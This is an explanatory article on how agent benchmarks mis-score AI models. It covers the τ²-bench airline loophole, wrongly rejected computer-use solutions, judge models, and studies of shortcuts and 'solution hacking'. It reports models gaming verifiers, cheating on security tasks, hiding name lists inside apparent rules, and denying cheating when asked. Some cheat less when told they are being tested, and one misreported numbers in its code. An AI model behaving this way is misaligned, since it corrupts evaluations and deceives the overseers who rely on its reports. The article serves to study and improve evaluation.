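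A third option is to have a person or a model judge the record of the agent's messages, commands and screenshots. A judge can recognise a route nobody planned for, but only if the record contains enough evidence. A change to a file or system setting may not appear in any screenshot.

### The basic economy ticket

In some of τ²-bench's airline tasks, a customer with a basic economy ticket asks to change flights. The policy forbids this, and the designers expected the agent to refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 found a way to help instead, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* prints part of its reasoning. The customer wanted to fly two days later. The model first noted that basic economy flights can't be changed. It then found a sentence in the policy saying that "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights". Since this customer wanted different flights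 and not just a different cabin, the model planned two steps:

1. Upgrade the reservation from basic economy to economy or business class, at extra cost to the customer.
2. Change the flights, which the policy allows for other classes.

The benchmark scored this as a failure. A refusal would leave the booking unchanged, so any upgrade would fail an exact comparison with that result, whatever the reason for it.

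Anthropic published two accounts of this behaviour in November 2025. The announcement calls the route "insightful (and legitimate)" and says that the model failed because the route was unanticipated. It adds that in other contexts, clever ways around intended constraints could count as reward hacking, or gaming the rules in unintended ways.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), a longer report on the model's capabilities and risks, says that the model exploited a loophole to reach an outcome that the policy "was designed to prevent". It also credits the model with reading the policy closely and genuinely trying to help. When one simulated customer needed to reschedule after a death in the family, the model wrote "This is heartbreaking" in its reasoning. The announcement gives the same account of what happened but emphasises the policy's wording, while the system card emphasises its purpose.

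The system card describes a second loophole. The model sometimes cancelled a basic economy booking and made a new one for the desired dates, reasoning that this was not a "modification". An example task from the original τ-bench makes that interpretation easier to understand, because its policy has separate rules for changing a ticket and cancelling it. The policy bans changes to basic economy tickets but lets customers cancel them within 24 hours of booking. The simulated customer, who booked 21 hours earlier, is instructed to ask for a different destination and, if that isn't possible, to have the agent cancel and rebook.

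Anthropic found that the model stopped using the loopholes when the policy stated that its purpose was to prevent any path to a modification. The company advises businesses to write policies precisely, especially when they want to prevent an outcome and not just one method of reaching it.

Anthropic also made a corrected version of the airline tasks, which dealt with the loopholes along with several other faults in setup and grading. The scores changed as follows:

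| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |

On the original tasks, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 scored almost the same, and Sonnet 4.5 was seven points ahead of Opus 4.1. On the corrected tasks, Opus 4.5 led by about ten points, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 were level. These figures don't show how much the loopholes alone lowered Opus 4.5's score, because Anthropic fixed all the tasks' problems at once. Anthropic recommends against using the airline section to compare models or to measure how well they follow policies.

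Anthropic had an interest in corrections that favoured its newest model, but others had found similar faults in the original τ-bench. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page lists known problems with 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. *SABER* (2025) also found contradictory booking policies in these tasks. In some shop tasks, the instruction was to "pay with the credit card" when the customer had several cards on file. According to *MAD-OPD*, the latest release of τ²-bench includes more than 75 fixes to the airline and shop tasks, so scores from different releases may not be comparable.

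### Whether the upgrade was a valid solution

The main argument for the upgrade is that the policy allows each step, and a model can only follow the policy it has. Basic economy is cheaper partly because it is inflexible, so a customer who moves to a more expensive class has arguably paid for the right to change flights. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, considers the behaviour aligned unless the agent has been explicitly told to follow the spirit of the rules. He says that human service staff have done the same for him, and that an airline that dislikes the result should fix the rule.

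On the other side, a ban on changing flights has little purpose if any agent can get around it in two permitted steps. A reader might infer that the policy bans the result as well as the direct method, and a specification includes what any reader should infer. The sentence about cabins is also ambiguous. "Without changing the flights" might apply only to the upgrade, in which case the model complied, because the flights stayed the same during that step. It might instead mean that a basic economy customer can change cabin only if they keep their flights, in which case the model broke the rule.

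Mowshowitz reports that Opus 4.5 treated the decision as difficult but leaned towards helping the customer, while Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 sided with the airline. This informal evidence suggests that the intended reading was not obvious from the text.

The upgrade is probably a valid unintended solution, because the policy's wording permits it and the airline receives the higher fare. In an optional third step mentioned in the system card, the agent moves the customer back to the cheaper class after changing the flights. This step is much harder to defend, because the customer then has a basic economy ticket for different flights, which the ban seems meant to prevent. If the airline refunds the fare difference, the customer also hasn't paid for the flexibility. A checker could accept the upgraded booking and still reject the downgraded one.

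The effect of the clearer wording suggests that the model would follow the airline's intention once it was explicit, but it doesn't establish what the original policy meant. Until the designers clarify the policy, a failure on such a task may show only that the model interpreted an ambiguous sentence differently than they did.

### Wrong verdicts on computer use

Agents that operate a browser or desktop can often choose between menus, keyboard shortcuts and typed commands. To investigate how often checkers wrongly fail these agents, Dong, Ma and colleagues audited 150 public attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures (*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, July 2026). Two vision models reviewed every attempt, using the agents' reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the attempts, including all those on which the models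 had disagreed.

The audit found that 23 of the 150 verdicts were wrong (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 cases (10.7%) the checker had rejected a valid solution, and in seven (4.7%) the task was broken. Another five cases were unclear.

| Benchmark | What the checker examines | Failures audited | Valid solutions rejected | Broken tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSWorld | Final state of a computer and its applications | 57 | 8 | 2 |
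| WebArena | Answers, web addresses and page contents | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | Records in business software | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | Answers to questions about the open web | 23 | 0 | 5 |

WebArena had the highest share of valid solutions rejected, at 21.7%, and Dong and colleagues attribute all five rejections to text matching. In one of them, an agent had to find which of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book. It correctly listed all five such posts but still failed.

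Counting broken tasks, 17.5% of the audited OSWorld verdicts were wrong. One task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data. AssistantBench's failures instead arose because its tasks depend on live websites. One agent got an error at one search engine and then, at another, a CAPTCHA, which is a test meant to keep out automated visitors.

The samples for individual benchmarks are small. With the same statistical method as the overall interval, the true rate of rejected valid solutions among failures could be between about 10% and 42% for WebArena, and as high as 14% for WorkArena. These intervals don't account for disagreement between reviewers. On the 104 attempts that everyone reviewed, the share of verdicts they judged wrong ranged from 7.7% for one model to 20.2% for one human group.

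The 15.3% is a share of failures, so the effect on a benchmark's score is smaller. If an agent scores 60% and the checker wrongly rejected 10.7% of its failures, accepting those solutions would add 0.107 × 40, or about four percentage points. The audit covered only failures, so it can't show how many passes were undeserved.

### Shell commands, file names and columns

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did check successes, using OSWorld-Verified, the version of OSWorld that the OSWorld attempts in the July audit also came from. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried 361 tasks, and the benchmark's scripts passed 55.9% of its attempts, or about 202. Two researchers reviewed all the passes and found none that were wrong. Among the failures, one researcher found 37 valid solutions and the other found 35, and they agreed on 34.

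Those 34 are about 21% of the roughly 159 failures. Accepting them would raise the model's score from 55.9% to about 65%. The July audit's figure for OSWorld was 14%, but its sample was small enough for the two results to be compatible.

Cui and colleagues give three examples of these rejections:

- A task asked for Chrome's language to be Korean. The agent changed it with shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, and the script accepted only the change made through the graphical interface.
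- Another task was to identify a photo of Mount Hua and rename the file after the mountain. The agent chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the accepted names included only alternatives such as "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg".
- A third task asked for a new column in a table that already had columns A and B. The agent put it in column D, while the script looked only at column C.

The clearest mistake by a checker involves the file name. "Shan" already means mountain, so the accepted name "Huashan Mountain" is as redundant as "Mount Huashan". The column case is more debatable, because a reader might reasonably expect a new column to go next to the existing ones.

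In the Chrome task, a command that properly changes the language setting is as valid as a series of clicks, unless the instructions tell the agent to use the settings page. Dong and colleagues also distinguish tasks that specify a method from tasks that don't. They warn that when a task does specify one, a checker that tests only the outcome will give credit for work done with the wrong tool. They recommend testing every checker on valid alternatives as well as wrong solutions.

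### Judges that can inspect the computer

Cui and colleagues also measured how often several kinds of judge model matched the human verdicts on Sonnet 4.5's attempts. A judge given the task and only the final screenshot matched on 73.8% of attempts, while one given screenshots from the last 15 steps matched on 83.7%.

Their own system, VAGEN, reached 92.9%. It uses an agent as the judge and lets it collect more evidence when necessary:

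1. The judge reads a summary of what the first agent did and looks at the final screenshot. The summary leaves out the first agent's plans, which may contain mistakes.
2. If the result is unclear, it looks at earlier screenshots.
3. If they don't settle the question, it runs commands or operates the computer to inspect files, settings and programs.

For the Chrome task, such a judge could open the browser and see which language it uses, however the first agent had changed it.

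VAGEN is only slightly more accurate overall than the scripts, which agreed with the human verdicts on 90.6% of 361 attempts. All 34 of the scripts' errors were rejections of valid solutions, whereas VAGEN, judging by the published rates, rejected about 11 valid solutions and accepted about 14 invalid ones. The human verdicts are slightly biased towards the scripts, because they defaulted to the script's result when the two reviewers disagreed. A judge that can operate the computer could also change the files or settings it is supposed to inspect, so Cui and colleagues recommend limiting its permissions.

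Screenshots also helped the two models in the July audit identify wrongly rejected solutions. With screenshots, one model identified 14 instead of 8, and the other identified 10 instead of 6.

### Plans that are correct but different

Some benchmarks grade an agent's plan without carrying it out, so there is no final state to inspect. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents one with 4,209 cases. In some, a model writes a complete plan and a list of tools, and in others it chooses the next few steps. A judge model then compares the model's answer with a reference plan. The judge's instructions are to treat the reference as only one possible solution and to mark a different plan wrong only if it has a real fault, such as a step that uses a result that isn't available yet.

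To test the judges, Sun and colleagues had human reviewers label 720 answers. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the reviewers about correctness most often, 92.2% of the time. The reviewers also marked 54 plans as "correct but different", meaning valid but different from the reference. The table compares the judges on those plans and on 213 correct plans that followed the reference.

| Judge | All 720 answers | 54 correct but different plans | 213 correct plans that follow the reference |
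| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.2% | 92.6% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5 | 88.6% | 96.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.6% | 94.4% | 95.8% |

Of the 54 plans that differed from the reference, Gemini 3 Pro accepted 50, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 51 and GPT-5 accepted 52. These numbers are too close to rank the judges. Gemini 3 Pro rejected a larger share of these plans than of those that followed the reference, but GPT-5 rejected a smaller share, so the results don't show a general bias against unfamiliar plans.

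The 54 plans were all valid, so they can't show whether a judge is too lenient. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on the different plans but agreed with people on only 78.6% of all answers. Nearly a quarter of the answers it accepted were wrong.

As in Yeadon and colleagues' physics tests, a correct reference made judging more accurate. Without one, Gemini 3 Pro's overall agreement fell from 92.2% to 80.8%. It accepted more wrong answers, and the share of correct answers it accepted fell from 97.1% to 89.8%.

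The same benchmark has a stricter rule that could reject valid plans. In some cases, Sun and colleagues add distractor tools that seem relevant but can't do what the task requires, and the judge must mark a plan as wrong if it uses any of them. In one example about the spread of clownfish, GPT-5's original plan received full marks. After the researchers added the distractors, its new plan scored zero because one step called a tool for looking up the names of marine species. The model's instructions listed this tool as available and included no warning that using it would count as an error. It is unclear from the published explanation whether the extra lookup would have stopped the plan from working. If the lookup was just unnecessary, the judge rejected a plan that could still have completed the task.

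## When a correct result no longer shows the intended ability

A checker that accepts every valid solution and rejects every invalid one can still produce a misleading score, because a model may reach a valid solution without using the ability the designers want to measure. A benchmark's construct validity is the degree to which its scores reflect that ability.

One task in the AutoLab benchmark concerns sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of steps that each compare two numbers in a list and swap them if they are in the wrong order. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a run of this task in which the agent submitted a published network with 60 comparisons and received full marks. The record of the run contained no independent search. The network's correctness is easy to establish, because a network for n numbers sorts every list if it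 sorts all 2ⁿ lists of zeros and ones. But the result doesn't show that the agent can discover sorting networks.

An invalid solution can also show much of the intended ability. For example, a GPU kernel that merges operations skilfully but mishandles the last block of data is invalid, even though writing it took most of the skill that KernelBench tests.

Shao and colleagues measure a shortcut's effect as the score with it minus the score without it. If an agent scores 1 by recalling a network and 0.4 by searching for one, the gap is 0.6. In their comparisons, the gap ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. Many runs have no matching score without the shortcut, so this range doesn't describe a typical task.

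### Renaming the parts of a task

One way to investigate a model's method is to change details that shouldn't matter. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,000 logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes trains and their cars, including which trains go east and which go west, and the model must find a minimal rule that explains the difference. In their simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. The intended rule is that a train goes east if it has a red car. A model can instead answer "train0 goes east, train1 goes west", which is right for every train in the puzzle.

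The researchers check each answer against the original puzzle and against a copy that renames the trains and cars but keeps their colours and other properties. A rule about red cars works on both versions, but a list of train names fails on the copy, which has no train0 or train1. The model answers only once, and the researchers don't need to see its reasoning.

The instructions require a rule that captures the pattern in the trains' properties. A list of names doesn't meet that specification, so passing one is a false acceptance. The table shows how often this happened.

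| Model | Hardest 250 puzzles solved with a real rule | Answers that passed only with the original names, out of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 |

Helff and colleagues blame the shortcut on a training method in which an automatic checker rewards correct answers. None of the models they classed as trained without this method took the shortcut. However, two OLMo-3 models trained with it didn't either, and the researchers had to make assumptions about how OpenAI trained its models.

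Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, rewarding one for answers that passed with the original names and the other for answers that passed with new names. About halfway through 500 training steps, the first copy began to score higher with the original names than with new ones, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. The other copy showed almost no gap. A weak checker can therefore teach a model to take a shortcut, at least at this size.

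### Cases where two rules disagree

Renaming can't distinguish between two rules that both ignore the names. In the example with two trains, "a train goes east if it has no blue car" is also correct before and after the renaming. A third train with a single green car would distinguish the rules, because it would go west under the rule about red cars and east under the rule about blue cars. Dong used the same approach on number sequences, by scoring networks separately at positions where the shortcut formula gives the wrong answer.

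Such cases can also expose faults in code. In GSO, a 2025 benchmark, models try to speed up real software libraries. One task involves a function that selects rows from a dataset. If the row numbers are consecutive, the library can take the whole block at once, which is about 100 times faster than collecting rows one by one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a quick check that looks only at the first, middle and last row numbers. In the list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4, those are 0, 2 and 4, the same as in the consecutive list 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. The code therefore returns row 3 instead of row 7. GSO's tests used consecutive, reversed and random lists. A random list rarely matches a consecutive one in all three positions, so the tests were unlikely to catch the fault.

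This method works only if someone thinks of the alternative rule, and it can't detect a shortcut that is correct for every allowed input. For example, no list of finite numbers can distinguish a kernel that returns 1/n from one that computes the mean of a softmax. The running time may hint at the shortcut, but otherwise someone has to read the solution.

### Reading the solution

GSO uses GPT-5 to judge whether a model's patch games the benchmark. GPT-5 receives the tests, an expert's patch, the model's patch and a list of criteria. It judges the patch several times, and the majority verdict counts. GSO's designers adjusted the system after checking hundreds of flagged patches by hand.

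On average, the detector flagged 30% of a model's attempts, and 18% of attempts were flagged but passed the correctness tests. For OpenAI's o3, that second share was 30%. GSO also requires a patch to achieve at least 95% of the expert's speedup, and only 1% to 5% of attempts met this requirement and were flagged. The effect on scores is therefore much smaller than 30%, though it was enough to move o3 from second place to sixth.

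Some flagged patches are hard to classify. In one task, an expert had sped up the exponential function in NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, by adding code for 16-bit numbers. GPT-5 instead stored the answer for each of the 65,536 possible 16-bit values. Unlike the three stored answers in the summing task, this table covers every input in that format. The designers object that the patch speeds up only the case the tests use and discards other features of the original function. Losing features that users rely on would make the patch invalid. The narrow speedup is a weaker objection, since the expert's code was also specific to 16-bit numbers.

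Judge models do better when cheating is obvious. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating on programming problems, and that hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

Another option is to ask the model for its rule. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), researchers graded both the rules and the grids that models produced for ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which a solver has to work out how coloured grids change and apply the same change to a new grid. When models received the grids as text, the best ones matched human accuracy, but their rules relied on superficial patterns more often than people's did. When models received images, their accuracy fell sharply, even though many of their rules captured the intended idea. Grading only the grids would therefore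 overstate the models' abstract reasoning with text and understate it with images. But a model's stated rule is only indirect evidence, because the model may have produced the grid in some other way.

### Solution hacking in science problems

The largest study of this kind covers mathematics, physics and chemistry. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, use the term "solution hacking" for a solution with a correct answer that meets three conditions:

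- a shortcut replaces a step that the problem is meant to test;
- the shortcut avoids the intended ability, and is not just another legitimate way of using it;
- the reasoning does not establish the answer independently.

Under this definition, a solution is not a hack just because it differs from the reference. In one example of a hack, the task was to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. The model recalled thallium sulphate and confirmed that it had the right percentage. It never calculated the percentages for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), so it had not ruled them out.

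To see whether people could apply the definition, the team had experts with PhDs label 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, one expert per solution. The experts classed 35.2% as hacks, but this is not an estimate of the rate among all solutions, because the sample deliberately included many that an earlier detector had flagged. The team then built a panel of three judge models, which agreed with the experts 75.4% of the time, and used it to measure how often hacking occurs.

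| Problems | Solutions flagged, all models | Solutions flagged, strongest version of each model family |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common textbook and school problems | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Olympiad-level problems | 28.3% | 16.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 37.4% | 26.3% |

These percentages include wrong answers, even though the definition requires a correct one, because the judges didn't know which answers were correct. For example, the panel flagged 60.4% of GPT-4.1's solutions to the harder problems, but only 10.1% of its answers were correct. The share of correct answers that the panel flagged is more relevant to a benchmark score. It ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1.

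Ren and colleagues describe all their rates as lower bounds, because the panel missed 39% of the hacks that experts had identified and wrongly flagged only 17% of the clean solutions. But clean solutions are more common, so the false flags can outnumber the misses. If h is the true share of hacks, the panel should flag a share of

0.61h + 0.17(1 − h).

By this formula, the 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam corresponds to a higher true rate of about 46%, while the 28.3% for Olympiad problems corresponds to a slightly lower one of about 26%. Below a true rate of about 30%, the panel would flag more solutions than it should. These error rates come from the unusual sample of 300 and don't apply everywhere, since the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to common problems. The results are convincing evidence that the rate rises with difficulty, but not of the exact rates.

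The team also told three models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to decline a problem. The strictest version of the prompt reduced correct answers on the hard problems from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. Correct answers that the panel considered clean fell from 34.7% to 31.3%. Flagged answers accounted for 4.8 of the 8.2 points lost and clean answers for the other 3.4, so the prompt also suppressed some legitimate solutions.

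On contest mathematics, changing the prompt raised the share of correct answers reached without a shortcut from 51.9% to 56.2%. So a model that takes a shortcut can, at least sometimes, solve the problem properly.

### When a search proves the answer

Ren and colleagues describe enumeration, or trying candidates one after another, as a common form of solution hacking. They accept it where it is an established method and the check is conclusive, but their main mathematical example of a hack arguably meets both conditions.

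The problem gives a 32-digit number N and asks for six consecutive primes whose product is N. The model calculated that the sixth root of N is about 200,162.3, so the primes had to be close to that number. It tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality, then multiplied sequences of six primes until one gave N. The researchers classed this as a hack because the model used a numerical search instead of the intended derivation and verified only that the product matched.

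But that check proves the answer, because every whole number above 1 has exactly one prime factorisation, apart from the order, so no other six primes can have the same product. A smaller version of the problem asks for three consecutive primes whose product is 1,001. The cube root of 1,001 is about 10, and the primes around it include 7, 11 and 13. Since 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001, no further argument is needed to exclude other primes. The model also used some number theory to decide where to search.

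Other searches don't fully justify the answer. A quadratic equation has at most two roots, so a model that finds two by trial has found them all, but a model that stops after one has not. In another of the study's examples, a model needed the length of the longest tour through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. It stated a formula from memory, checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and used it for 1,038. Three small cases don't prove a general formula, so the model didn't justify its answer, even though the answer is correct.

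### Unintended solutions to security tasks

The same problem affects tests of how well models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. In these tests, NIST applies its intent-based definition of cheating even if the model misunderstood what the evaluator wanted or broke no explicit rule. NIST argues that an unintended solution may not predict performance outside the benchmark and can make comparisons unfair to models that keep to the intended task.

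CAISI, NIST's centre for AI standards and testing, searched its old test records with a language model and had people confirm the successful cases. On Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, it found that GPT-5 had used a published solution in three cases and o3 in one. On a private version of CVE-Bench, several models produced the required effect on a server without exploiting the intended vulnerability. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found two unintended solutions by o3 and five by o4-mini. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common.

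*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), an audit from July 2026, tested 22 models on 23 Cybench tasks and reported that 37.1% of passes involved cheating. Counting those passes as failures lowers the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Kouremetis contrasts the 37.1% with the 0.3% of Cybench records in which NIST found cheating. Because NIST's figure is a share of all records, not just passes, a fairer comparison is with the 15.4% of all attempts in the audit that passed with cheating.

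The remaining difference is about fiftyfold. The newer audit used different models and gave every agent web search tools. It also counted a pass as cheated whenever the record contained signs of cheating, which could include cases where the model would have solved the task anyway.

The instructions did not forbid searching for solutions in the condition that produced the 37.1%, so although those passes violated the evaluator's intent, many may not have broken a stated rule. When the prompt listed forbidden actions and warned that they would result in failure, the share of attempts with any cheating, successful or not, fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, and the cheating that remained broke explicit rules.

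The UK's AI Security Institute uses a definition closer to the specification, counting actions that go outside a task's scope or break its rules. In its July 2026 tests of five models, attempts to cheat ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models did not admit to cheating when asked. The institute checks its published capability results by hand to keep such attempts from affecting them.

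### Whether newer models cheat less

In December 2026, several news outlets reported that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat much less than others. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in which the safety testing company Gray Swan reports how often 20 models cheated in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. The title of Cawley's (2026) TechRadar article, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, comes from a warning that 何 (2026) attributes to Gray Swan in *OpenAI與Anthropic新模型評測出爐 複雜任務作弊率大降至5%以下*.

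GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The uncertainty is large, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Newer models don't always cheat less. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from November 2026, cheated in 18.6% of runs, while the older Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1%. Ren and colleagues also found an exception in their science problems, where Claude Opus 4.8 hacked more solutions than Opus 4.7.

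These scenarios test an agent's conduct, so they don't show how far benchmark scores overstate ability. In one, an agent had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a large file another team was using. That is harmful, unlike returning the correct constant in a KernelBench task.

A model may also behave differently when it is told that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026), a researcher at Goodhart Labs, added a line to one task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The researcher calls the work very tentative. On the lab's own unfinished benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although Gray Swan reports the same rate for both. In some runs Fable 5.2 also misreported the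 numbers in its code, so a judge that read only its explanation would have missed the cheating.

Goodhart Labs also found in November 2026 that Fable 5.2 worked for less time when a shortcut was available, even though the model rarely took it. Counting how often the model cheated would not reveal this effect. If the model was trying less hard, its score on such a task might understate its ability.

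### What should count towards the score

Evaluators disagree about whether to credit valid shortcuts. Suppose a GPU programming benchmark has ten tasks, one of which is to compute the mean of a softmax. Model A returns 1/n on that task and runs 100 times faster than PyTorch, but only matches PyTorch's speed on the other nine. Model B writes ordinary fused kernels that run twice as fast as PyTorch on all ten.

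One option is to give full credit to any solution that meets the specification. Both models then pass every task, and A has an average speedup of 10.9 compared with B's 2. This rule is clear and doesn't require graders to judge the models' methods. KernelBench's prompt permits algorithmic changes, and a programmer who noticed that the answer was always 1/n would be right to use it. Mowshowitz defends the airline upgrade on a similar principle, that whoever writes the rules should fix the loopholes. But comparing the averages makes A look five times better at GPU programming, when its whole advantage comes from one line of algebra. A geometric mean reduces the effect of that task and gives A a speedup of about 1.6, which is lower than B's.

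NIST's definition suggests a stricter rule, that only solutions that fit the evaluator's intent count. A then gets no credit for the softmax task, and B leads clearly. This measures GPU programming better, but a model would have to do pointless work to pass. The task may also not state the evaluator's intent, and researchers can disagree about which solutions fit it, as they did over KernelBench's diagonal-matrix shortcut. The rule could even reward models for disguising shortcuts, since a kernel that returns a constant can include loops whose results it never uses. In some of its answers to the train puzzles, GPT-5 already hid a list of names inside what looked like a rule.

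A third position is to report both results. Model A passes ten tasks, nine by the intended method, and model B passes all ten by the intended method. Kouremetis publishes separate rates for passes with and without cheating, Ren and colleagues do the same for correct answers with and without hacking, and GSO's leaderboard has an optional adjustment. Reporting both results credits a valid solution without treating it as evidence of a skill the model didn't use. However, someone still has to classify the methods, and judges make mistakes. The lower figure can also understate a model's ability, because A might have written a good kernel without the shortcut.

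Reporting both is the most informative choice for valid shortcuts. It should not be used to give partial credit for invalid solutions, such as the lists of train names, which fail the specification under any of these positions.

Designers can also test A directly by changing the task so that the shortcut no longer works. They could ask for a weighted sum of the softmax results instead of the plain mean. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the input (1, 2, 3) gives about 2.58 and (3, 2, 1) gives about 1.42, so returning a constant fails. The kernel needs almost the same operations as before, and its speed shows whether A can write a fast one.
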